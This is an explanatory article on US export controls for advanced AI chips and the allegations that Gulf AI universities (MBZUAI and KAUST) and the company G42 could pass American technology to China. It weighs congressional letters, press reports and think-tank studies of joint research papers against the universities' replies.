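# Gulf AI universities, Chinese researchers and US technology security

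## MBZUAI, KAUST and the US controls on AI chips

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia are state-backed research universities that use advanced American chips for AI work. Both employ Chinese researchers or publish with them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of these chips to China, partly to avoid helping the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Some US lawmakers, a research group in Washington and several press reports warn that China could get American technology through the two universities despite the restrictions. The universities say that they hold their chips legally and under controls, and that their work with Chinese colleagues is normal academic collaboration.

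### The two universities

The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced MBZUAI in 2019 and funds it. The university is named after the country's current president and took its first graduate students in early 2021. Eric Xing, an American-trained computer scientist who came from Carnegie Mellon University, has been its president since then. MBZUAI is small, with hundreds of students, and teaches little besides AI and related fields. It also builds language models, including the Arabic-English model Jais, developed with a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. The university supplies trained people and research to a national programme that, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025), has drawn in Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

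KAUST is older than MBZUAI and covers more fields. It opened in 2009 on the Red Sea coast north of Jeddah, with an endowment from King Abdullah that press reports put at $10 billion or more. It is a graduate university of science and engineering whose fields include AI, marine biology, solar energy and materials science. Edward Byrne, a neurologist and former head of King's College London, became its president in 2024. KAUST matters to Saudi Arabia's AI plans because it supplies researchers and owns Shaheen III, one of the most powerful supercomputers in the Middle East. Humain, a separate state-backed company, handles the commercial side of those plans.

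### How the United States controls a chip

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which chips such as Nvidia's A100 do in parallel. Hospitals, chatbot companies and weapons laboratories can all use the same chips. Under the Chinese government's policy of "military-civil fusion", commercial advances in AI and semiconductors should also serve the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists that policy as one reason for the American controls, along with keeping a lead in advanced chips and slowing China's progress in defence and intelligence.

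The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. The main technical measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, above the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category.

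An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults other departments and may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions on who can use the chips and how the buyer must guard them. BIS presumes denial for some destinations and reviews applications case by case for others. After the first sale, a buyer in Abu Dhabi may need a new licence to send a controlled chip to another country, or sometimes just to another firm in the same city.

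BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules must have a licence. The list includes all of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Listing does not forbid people elsewhere to talk to a listed university, hire its graduates or write papers with its staff.

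### How the controls reached the Gulf

In October 2022 BIS required licences to export advanced AI chips, including the A100, to China. A university in Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia could still buy an A100 without one. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips, just under the limits, for Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 contains countries of concern over missile technology, which at that time included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. From 17 November 2023 a chip also needed a licence if the buyer, wherever it was located, had its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China. This put a Chinese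 company's Dubai office in much the same position as its head office in Shenzhen. BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it still enforces the headquarters requirement.

The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing scheme. It exempted the United States and 18 partners and set a presumption of denial for licences to China, Russia and North Korea. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would have faced caps on computing power, with a route to approval for individual data centres. The rule would also have limited Chinese access to chips through foreign cloud services. None of this took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. BIS went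 back to enforcing the earlier requirements, so the Gulf universities still needed licences.

The next changes mostly loosened the controls. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China itself from presumed denial to case-by-case review. This weakens the argument that Washington cannot tolerate any such chip in Chinese hands, though selling one without a licence remains illegal.

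The most important change for MBZUAI came in July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS took the UAE out of Group D:4 and placed it among more trusted destinations. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) connects this step with the country's standing as a major US defence partner. Advanced chips still needed a licence unless the recipient and every end user had approval. The approved entities were UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the approvals for G42 and Core42 lapse on 6 April 2027 unless the two become US companies before then.

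MBZUAI is on none of these lists. The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and agencies' contractors and grantees, and the rule does not make clear whether a state university counts as an agency. If MBZUAI is not an agency, it needs a licence or its own approval to receive advanced chips. Delivering the chips to G42 for installation at the university might not avoid this requirement, since every end user must have approval. Saudi Arabia received no comparable upgrade, and KAUST buys chips under licence, with conditions on who may use the machines.

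BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule only on 19 November 2026, in a document that also set new limits on remote access, meaning the use of a chip's computing power from elsewhere. Those limits matter here because the warnings about the universities conflate three ways technology might reach China. Chips could be moved there, restricted people or institutions could use the chips where they are, or researchers could take knowledge there. US law treats each differently, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

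### Diversion of the chips

Diversion, the clearest breach of the three, is when an approved buyer passes controlled goods to a forbidden one. If KAUST or MBZUAI shipped a controlled chip to China without a licence, or handed it to a Chinese company's local office, the transfer would be illegal no matter how the chip was later used.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as presenting a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The absence of Saudi Arabia and the UAE from that list is weak reassurance, because the list was meant to add a licence requirement, and chips for Saudi Arabia and most buyers in the UAE already needed a licence. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, which makes inspection easier there than in many places.

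Proof that chips had been diverted would be physical or documentary: a chip missing from a university's inventory, a serial number that turns up in a Chinese data centre, shipping papers, payments to a broker, or a prosecution. Because a supercomputer is a fixed installation, an auditor can count its processors. The number of Chinese researchers on a campus is weak evidence of diversion.

### Use by restricted people or institutions

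Someone working for a Chinese institution can use a chip in the Gulf either on campus or by logging in from Beijing. Until recently, US law did little to restrict remote use. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it repeated this view in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that before November 2026 the controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to places where the chips could not be sent without a licence.

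In May 2025 BIS announced that suppliers may need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that their chips will be used to train AI models for a party headquartered in China and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy also covers US citizens and residents who help with such training through a contract or a job, which would include Americans on a Gulf university's staff. The policy depends on knowledge of the end use, which an ordinary research project with a Chinese university would rarely provide.

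The November 2026 rule is broader and requires a licence when a party knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to an entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, counted across linked data centres. That is about 2,400 A100s or 760 of Nvidia's later H100s. The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its use after the purchase. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

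Two features limit the control's reach into a university. A Chinese academic who borrows a few dozen processors for an experiment is far below the threshold. The control also depends on where an entity has its headquarters, not on a user's citizenship. A Chinese citizen on MBZUAI's payroll works for an Emirati institution, so on a plain reading that person's use of the university's own machines does not count towards the 12 million. Use by a Chinese university with an account on the same machines probably would count, since BIS describes the control in terms of "an entity". The conditions of a particular licence can be stricter, and breaching them is a violation even where the general rule would allow the access.

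Remote use in 2023 or 2024 may have been lawful even if the same arrangement would need a licence today. That is open to argument, because BIS has now made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access.

The best evidence of restricted use would be the operator's own records: lists of accounts, each user's employer, login addresses and logs of computing jobs. Contracts for computing time and the text of the export licence would also help. Published papers are weaker evidence. If a paper's acknowledgements list KAUST supercomputer time and one of its authors is at a Chinese university, the two groups shared results, but the author in Saudi Arabia may have run the job alone.

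### Knowledge carried by people and papers

Export law can also apply when nothing crosses a border. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, showing or giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Similarly, if MBZUAI held controlled American chip-design data and released it to a Chinese employee, that could be a "deemed reexport" to China, subject to some exceptions for regular staff.

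"Technology" here means information for developing, producing or using a controlled item, such as design files or manufacturing know-how. A student who trains a model on an A100 does not learn how to make one, so access to the computer is not by itself a deemed export. BIS also left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement in its 2022 chip controls, then invited comments on the question until December 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records.

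Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published information, including papers, conference talks and freely available code. It also exempts manuscripts that authors send to foreign co-authors or reviewers with the intention of publishing them. Section 734.8 exempts the results of "fundamental research", which is work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption for results does not extend to everything used in a project, so a laboratory cannot pass controlled software to a colleague merely because they plan to write a paper with it. Results that the researchers decide to keep secret lose the exemption.

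A computer-vision paper by authors at MBZUAI and Beihang University, written for an open conference, would ordinarily need no US licence, even though Beihang is on the Entity List. Trained models are in a similar position. The diffusion rule controlled the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of some advanced AI models, but the November 2026 rule removed that control.

Research that is legal to publish can still pose a security risk. A method for tracking objects in video, for example, could be useful to the PLA, and once it is published, a Chinese military laboratory can read it whether or not a Chinese co-author helped to write it. A critic of joint papers must therefore be worried about more than the finished text: the skill people gain by working together, the unpublished details they exchange, or early access to results.

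Each version of that worry needs different evidence. A joint paper shows that its authors collaborated. Funding from a Chinese defence body, or a co-author in a military laboratory, would make a military purpose more likely. If a method from the paper later appeared in a PLA system, that would show a military benefit. To establish a breach of US export law, an investigator would normally have to identify a specific controlled, unpublished technology and the person who received it.

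## What US lawmakers have alleged about MBZUAI and G42

The main congressional allegation about MBZUAI is one paragraph in a letter about G42. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) sent the letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024. In it, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the committee, asked Raimondo to investigate G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. Gallagher wrote that the company worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned firms.

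In November 2023, The New York Times reported that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to cut its ties with Chinese firms such as Huawei, the US-sanctioned telecoms equipment maker that supplied G42's technology infrastructure (cited in Fortune, 2023). Gallagher later made a similar complaint about a university.

### From G42 to MBZUAI

Gallagher's argument starts with Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive. Peng Xiao had held leadership positions at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati company DarkMatter, which Gallagher described as a G42 affiliate that develops spyware. Gallagher also tied him to a wide network of Emirati and Chinese companies that, he wrote, support China's policy of military-civil fusion. He then linked G42 to MBZUAI as follows:

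- In June 2023 G42 signed a research partnership with Petuum, an American AI company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University.
- Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, founded Petuum, and the Chinese technology group Tencent was a leading early investor in it.
- Xing and Peng Xiao both hold leadership positions at MBZUAI.
- MBZUAI has "extensive relationships" with Chinese universities that US export rules restrict as military end users.

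Gallagher urged BIS to investigate whether G42 and Peng Xiao were using their connections with Carnegie Mellon, Petuum and MBZUAI "to facilitate illicit technology transfer", but did not claim to know that they were. Presumably he feared that American research would pass from Carnegie Mellon to Petuum or MBZUAI, and from there to G42 or a Chinese university, though he did not describe a route. The links he cited are all associations between people or institutions, and he identified no technology that had moved and nobody in China who had received it. Those associations may be enough to justify an inquiry, since BIS can obtain records that outsiders cannot, but they are far from evidence of a breach.

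Gallagher also raised links to Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2020 and set up a state-backed AI institute in Beijing. He wrote that Zhu had known Xing for decades, lectured at conferences with him, and worked on joint projects with the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, a G42 subsidiary. Senior researchers in the same field are commonly friends and speak at the same conferences, so this adds little to the case against MBZUAI.

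The letter ends with a request that Commerce examine whether G42 and 13 named subsidiaries and affiliates belong on the Entity List. Five of the 13 are DarkMatter companies in mainland China and Hong Kong. Neither MBZUAI nor Petuum is among the 13, so the university itself would have faced no new restriction even if Commerce had agreed to the whole request.

### The sources behind the letter

Four of the letter's six footnotes cite press reports about G42 and BGI, a Chinese genetics company that worked with G42 on Covid testing. The other two cite a Newsweek investigation of Zhu and a Georgetown University study of his Beijing institute. Gallagher based some other claims on "documents reviewed by the Committee", which the committee has not published, and gave no source for several more.

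| Claim | Support that Gallagher gave |
|---|---|
| G42 has ties to Huawei and BGI | Reports by The New York Times and the Associated Press |
| BGI's genetic data could serve Chinese state surveillance | Reports by CNN and Reuters |
| Zhu did Pentagon-funded research while in a Chinese talent programme | Newsweek |
| Peng Xiao is executive director of a Pegasus subsidiary in Beijing | The Wire China, named without a full reference |
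| Peng Xiao's network of companies supports military-civil fusion | Unpublished committee documents |
| Xing and Zhu have a decades-long relationship | Unpublished committee documents |
| G42 has a partnership with Petuum, in which Tencent invested | None |
| Xing and Peng Xiao both hold leadership positions at MBZUAI | None |
| MBZUAI has extensive relationships with restricted Chinese universities | None |
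| MBZUAI's chairman called for the UAE and China to cooperate on AI | A quotation from an op-ed in Chinese state media, with no title or date |

The lawmakers' allegations are best supported on G42's commercial ties and least supported on the university. Some of the unsourced claims are easy to check because MBZUAI's appointments and its researchers' co-authors are largely public. The claim about Peng Xiao's network is harder to check, and it matters most because the suspicion of MBZUAI depends on the suspicion of him.

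Six days after Gallagher's letter, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), publicity from the House Select Committee on the CCP, linked G42 to a Chinese scientist who, it alleged, "stole millions of dollars" worth of research that the US military had funded at UCLA. The letter itself had not accused Zhu of theft, and the Newsweek headline in its footnotes is about money that the United States gave Zhu.

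### The replies

G42 "categorically denied" the allegations on 11 January, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). The company called partnerships with some Chinese companies standard industry practice. It also claimed that since 2022 its strategy had been "not to engage with Chinese companies" in advanced technologies.

That date is hard to reconcile with other accounts. G42 entered a new partnership with BGI on the Emirati genome programme in March 2023, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy. G42 announced only in December 2023 that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, according to Fortune (2023). "We cannot work with both sides," Peng Xiao told the Financial Times. G42 could answer that a strategy takes time to carry out, or that it did not mean to include genomics in advanced technologies.

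Petuum denied any involvement in illicit technology transfer and any connection with China's government, defence industry, or research and commercial organisations. Its statement did not address Tencent's investment. Xing has separately defended MBZUAI.

Gallagher had asked Commerce to explain by 2 February 2024 why any company on his list did not belong on the Entity List. No public answer is known. When the House Select Committee on the CCP recounted the affair six months later in its *Letter to NSA on Microsoft's Billion Dollar Partnership with UAE Firm G42* (2024), it mentioned only what G42 did next.

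### G42 sells its Chinese holdings and Microsoft invests

In February 2024 G42 announced that its investment arm had sold all its stakes in Chinese companies, including an estimated $100 million holding in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that Gallagher welcomed the news. His letter may have hastened the sale, but White House officials had reportedly raised G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023, and Peng Xiao had promised to choose the American side a month before the letter.

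In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the CIA had sent an officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted. The officer looked into Peng Xiao and the company's Chinese ties, then gradually took on the role of telling Emirati officials what Washington wanted changed. The mission reportedly eased American suspicions, though the officer assessing G42 had also ended up helping it to pass.

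Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The deal came with a binding security framework drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

Huawei was pushed out of one company, but the Washington Institute counted several new Emirati deals with Huawei in 2023 and another in February 2024, the month G42 announced its sale. G42's old China fund also stayed in Abu Dhabi. According to the Select Committee, the state-linked investment firm Lunate was managing it by 2025.

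### Two later letters

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, succeeded Gallagher as chairman. He and Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan a letter dated 10 July 2024 and released the next day. The first phase of the Microsoft deal restricted transfers of sensitive technology to G42, but negotiations were under way on a second phase that would involve exporting such technology to the UAE. Before that phase went ahead, the chairmen wanted the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to report on G42's ties to the CCP and the PLA. They asked the council to consider research and engineering advances as well as hardware.

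McCaul and Moolenaar also asserted, without giving a source, that G42 still had active ties to China-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. The only evidence they cited for G42's links to China was Gallagher's letter, so their letter does not corroborate his. They also requested an intelligence assessment, which suggests that they did not yet have one that settled the matter.

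The next letter came after President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and agreed to let the UAE buy large numbers of advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) sent it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 27 June. Moolenaar, who signed it alone, praised the deal and proposed eight terms for it and similar deals. He wanted chips that report their location, limits based on total computing power instead of the number of chips, a ban on Emirati investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors, and a requirement that companies train the most advanced models only in the United States.

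The most important of Moolenaar's terms for a university is a ban on "physical or remote access by Chinese entities or nationals" to advanced AI data centres that use American technology. Unlike the November 2026 remote-access rule, the ban would depend on a person's nationality as well as an institution's headquarters. If Commerce applied it to a university's computing centre, a Chinese citizen employed by MBZUAI or KAUST could not use the machines even for work unrelated to China. Moolenaar did not discuss that case, and he was writing about much larger commercial deals.

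MBZUAI appears only in the January 2024 letter. None of the three letters names KAUST, and no other committee letter is known to do so.

### The missile software allegation

The most serious public allegation against G42 came from the press. On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 gave Huawei technology that then helped China extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. US officials believed it would give Chinese fighter pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

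Two people familiar with the intelligence described the transfer to Huawei to the Financial Times, and two described the use in missiles. None of the underlying intelligence is public. The newspaper reported that it was unclear whether G42 knew the PLA would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the newspaper's report unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), but still urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. In January 2024, G42 denied having links to China's "military industrial complex", but that general denial came nearly two years before the newspaper's report and did not address missile software.

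If the allegation is true, technology from an Abu Dhabi AI company reached a Chinese weapon through a commercial partner, which is the kind of outcome Gallagher warned about. That would also make G42's assurances about its past harder to accept. But the allegation concerns software rather than American chips, and the transfer predates both the sale of G42's Chinese holdings and the Microsoft agreement. Neither Middle East Eye nor FDD mentions MBZUAI in its account. Implicating the university would require evidence that its staff or research played a part.

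### The argument over selling chips to the Gulf

On 19 November 2025, less than a month after the Financial Times report, the Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised that BIS would monitor compliance, but did not publish the requirements. *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg report by Hawkins, cited people familiar with the wider agreements who said that these included terms against diversion but would not describe the security conditions on the chips. Some administration officials had warned that the equipment, or AI systems built with it, could benefit China's military.

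Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, objected the next day. In a statement (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025), he called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake", made "without guardrails or meaningful concessions", and demanded a briefing. Commerce had announced guardrails, so he was wrong if he meant there were none, but outsiders cannot judge whether they are strong enough. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who favours the sales, also wanted Commerce to publish the requirements, though mainly so that companies would know what to build.

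The administration presented the sales as a way to keep the world's AI industry running on American technology. Soliman added that the United States must build more computing capacity with overseas partners to stay ahead of China. He considered 35,000 chips a modest number, about 7% of what a one-gigawatt data centre would need, but expected the approvals to make much larger sales possible. Supporters also argue that refusing the sales would push the UAE towards China. G42's break with Huawei is some evidence that access to American technology gives the United States leverage. But a diplomatic adviser to the UAE's president said in 2022 that the country had "no interest in choosing sides between great powers", and its continued dealings with Huawei suggest that he meant it.

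Washington then went further with the July 2026 rule, which freed G42 from needing a licence for advanced chips. The Federal Register notice keeps the separate licence requirements for dangerous end uses and end users. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change partly by the UAE's support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. G42 now had easier access to American chips than MBZUAI, although Gallagher had proposed G42, and not MBZUAI, for the Entity List two and a half years earlier.

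In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) thought it unclear what the United States had received in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted Lutnick to testify about the security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that the rule also promised favourable treatment for chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm that had used a cryptocurrency linked to the Trump family in a $2 billion deal.

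Moolenaar was more positive about the remote-access rule that Commerce released on 16 November 2026. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed it as an answer to loopholes that China had exploited "for years", but did not mention the Gulf or its universities.

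## What papers, staff and appointments show about MBZUAI's links to China

Gallagher's January 2024 letter claimed, without giving a source, that MBZUAI had extensive relationships with restricted Chinese universities. Later that year Cheryl Yu, a fellow at the Washington think tank Jamestown Foundation, published two studies that give names and titles. *China Brief Volume 24 Issue 16* (Hope, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an August issue of Jamestown's newsletter, covers the university's leaders, trustees and company partners. *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* (Yu, 2024), published in September, covers research papers and careers.

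Yu used public records in English and Chinese: staff biographies, award announcements, company news and the database of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many leading computing journals. Anyone can check these records, but they rarely show what colleagues exchanged in private. Yu studied only MBZUAI, so her work cannot show whether it has more Chinese links than other universities in its field.

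### Awards, board seats and companies

The August study lists nine people at MBZUAI with "potential" connections to Chinese technology transfer. Three are on the list only because of honorary positions. Daniela Rus of MIT and Michael Brady of Oxford are honorary professors at Chinese universities, and Anil Jain is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. For Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive and an MBZUAI trustee, Yu just refers the reader to the Select Committee.

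Xing replied in a letter to Jamestown, which published it with the study. He accused Yu of "guilt-by-association" and answered some of her claims person by person.

| Person | Link that Yu reported | Xing's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Xing, president | A Beijing talent official named him a "Zhongguancun Overseas Strategic Scientist" in 2017 | A one-time honour at a Silicon Valley event, with no pay, travel or continuing duties |
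| Kai-Fu Lee, trustee | An honour from groups linked to the united front, the Communist Party's network for winning influence outside the party; a board seat at a think tank under China's science ministry | Yu did not show how either affected his work as a trustee |
| Andrew Yao, founding board member | A Chinese government friendship award in 2005 | No involvement with MBZUAI since 2020 |
| Min Wanli, advisory board | Honours from Zhejiang province's talent programmes; a seat on the science ministry's AI advisory committee | No record that he attended a meeting; MBZUAI has ended the appointment |
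| Shao Ling, first provost | He attended a 2012 event held by Guangdong's foreign experts bureau | None |

Xing has the stronger argument here. A friendship award from 2005 is almost no evidence about a university founded in 2019, and attending an event is not much better. The Zhongguancun title is slightly more interesting, because Yu found an official document that calls the office behind it a "technology transfer cooperation platform". Xing did not dispute that description, but replied that several other Chinese American scholars at US universities had received the same title. The title suggests that officials in Beijing hoped to get something from Xing, but there is no sign that they got it.

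By early 2025 Lee had left the board and Lisa Su, head of the American chip designer AMD, had joined it, according to *Silicon Oasis*, an article by the pseudonymous contributor Masa Rick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Peng Xiao was still a trustee.

Yu also raised Xing's American funding. In January 2024 a project on which he is a co-investigator won $4 million from the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies. In her summary, Yu claims on this basis that MBZUAI, "and thus PRC researchers", had received American defence resources. The body of the study does not support that claim, because it describes a grant to a project involving Xing, who is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Xing says that he does the work in the United States and has disclosed both jobs to the universities and the funders. A critic could still worry that one person leads a foreign state's AI university while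 doing research for the Pentagon, though the Pentagon presumably knew about both roles when it funded the project.

Xing's letter does not mention the Chinese companies in the study. In March 2023 MBZUAI agreed to set up a joint laboratory with Beijing Infinite Brain Technology, which develops digital treatments for brain disorders. The same month it formed a partnership in biological computing with BioMap, a company that Baidu's chief executive founded. Huawei had also supported researchers affiliated with MBZUAI and given them computing time on its processors. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing*, published on 12 September 2024, Xing said that as president he had not dealt with the Chinese government or state enterprises on policy, partnerships or sponsorships. None of these three companies is formally a state enterprise, so his statement could be true even if all of the partnerships existed.

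Huawei supplied computing power to people in Abu Dhabi, whereas US officials fear that Abu Dhabi will supply it to Chinese companies. The case still shows that a company under US sanctions had working relationships with researchers at a university that held American chips.

### Joint papers with the PLA and the Seven Sons

Yu's September study is considerably stronger. It identifies papers that MBZUAI researchers wrote with people at all of the Seven Sons and at four PLA institutions: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Information Engineering University, the Army Engineering University and the Academy of Military Sciences. NUDT is on the Entity List.

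The papers with PLA institutions are mostly about networks. One describes a more secure and efficient way to send messages over 5G. Another, with NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences, proposes a way to detect faults in the Internet of Things (everyday devices and sensors connected to a network). A third, with the Army Engineering University, uses a digital twin, a virtual copy of a system, to protect wireless networks against cyberattack. One of its co-authors was at the University of Houston.

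Yu's appendix gives 22 examples of papers co-written with the Seven Sons. By her account, 17 had Chinese funding, two had none, and three did not disclose any. She does not name the funders, so grants from a civilian science foundation and a defence ministry would both appear as "Yes". Only two of the 22 papers have co-authors at American institutions.

One of those two is *Understanding Whitening Loss in Self-supervised Learning*, by researchers at MBZUAI, Beihang University, the University of California, Merced, and Google, with Chinese funding. Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled images. The model can "collapse", giving much the same output for every image, and whitening counters this by making the parts of the output vary independently. Better image recognition could help a military analyst sort surveillance pictures, and it could equally help a hospital or a photo app.

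The other paper, *Dynamic Spiking Framework for Graph Neural Networks*, has co-authors at Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft and no Chinese funding. It is about networks whose artificial neurons send signals in brief pulses, as brain cells do, which can save energy.

A third example, *A Comprehensive Detection Method for the Lateral Movement Stage of APT Attacks*, has Chinese funding and no American co-author. An "advanced persistent threat" (APT) is an intruder who stays inside a computer network for a long time, and lateral movement is the intruder's spread from one machine to another. The method is defensive, but knowing how defenders detect intrusions could also help intruders. Yu makes a similar point, saying that NUDT and the Information Engineering University take part in China's cyber operations.

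Yu calls it "plausible" that MBZUAI's American chips are being used in research that helps the PLA, but she does not document a case. Her appendix does not record the hardware used, and many of the topics, such as the effect of special characters on password security, probably do not need a large cluster of advanced chips. She also acknowledges that much of the joint work takes theoretical approaches to narrow problems.

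### Mohsen Guizani's 167 articles

Yu's largest figure is for Mohsen Guizani, a professor who works on networks and cybersecurity and had co-authored at least 167 articles in IEEE journals with researchers at Chinese institutions. In 31 of them, a co-author came from a "PLA-affiliated" university. In the notes, Yu defines that term to include both the Seven Sons and the PLA's own universities, so the 31 articles are not all collaborations with the armed forces.

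She also does not say when the 167 articles were published, and Guizani had a long career before he came to Abu Dhabi. When MBZUAI (2022) announced on 20 January 2022 that he was joining from Qatar University, he had published more than 800 papers. By July 2024 his entry in a computer science bibliography, dblp's *Mohsen Guizani*, listed 987 journal articles and 383 conference papers. If both counts are about right, more than half of his output predates his job at MBZUAI. His Chinese collaborations may have grown faster than the rest of his work, but it is very likely that some of the 167 articles also predate the job.

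At least one of the relationships seems to predate the university. Yu names Gao Jianbin, who has run projects for a PLA information security centre, as one of Guizani's collaborators. Guizani's MBZUAI staff profile lists "J Gao", who is probably the same person, as a co-author of a 2017 paper on sharing medical records.

Other papers clearly date from Guizani's time at MBZUAI. The fault-detection paper with NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences came out in November 2023. Five of the Seven Sons papers in Yu's appendix also appear in Guizani's dblp entry under 2023 or 2024. One of those five, on detecting intrusions in connected vehicles, went online on 23 December 2021, four weeks before MBZUAI announced his appointment, so he presumably did most of the work elsewhere. The other four and the fault-detection paper bring the number of such articles from his MBZUAI years to at least five.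 The maximum is Yu's total of 31, and sorting those by date would give the exact number.

His publication rate also limits what a paper with his name on it can prove. His dblp entry lists 76 journal articles for 2024 by July, or nearly three a week. Someone who publishes at that rate is usually one of several contributors, and a co-author in another country may well have run the experiments on their own machines.

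Xing wrote the letter before the September study and promised to respond later to claims about "a Tunisian American colleague", presumably Guizani. The Q&A of 12 September appeared six days after the study but mentions neither Guizani nor the PLA. The closest it comes to a reply is the statement that affiliations and joint appearances "with people of Chinese background" are standard among leading academics. This does not address Yu's objection to the NUDT co-authors, which concerns their employer and would apply to researchers of any background. No more direct reply from the university is known.

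### Researchers who moved or held two posts

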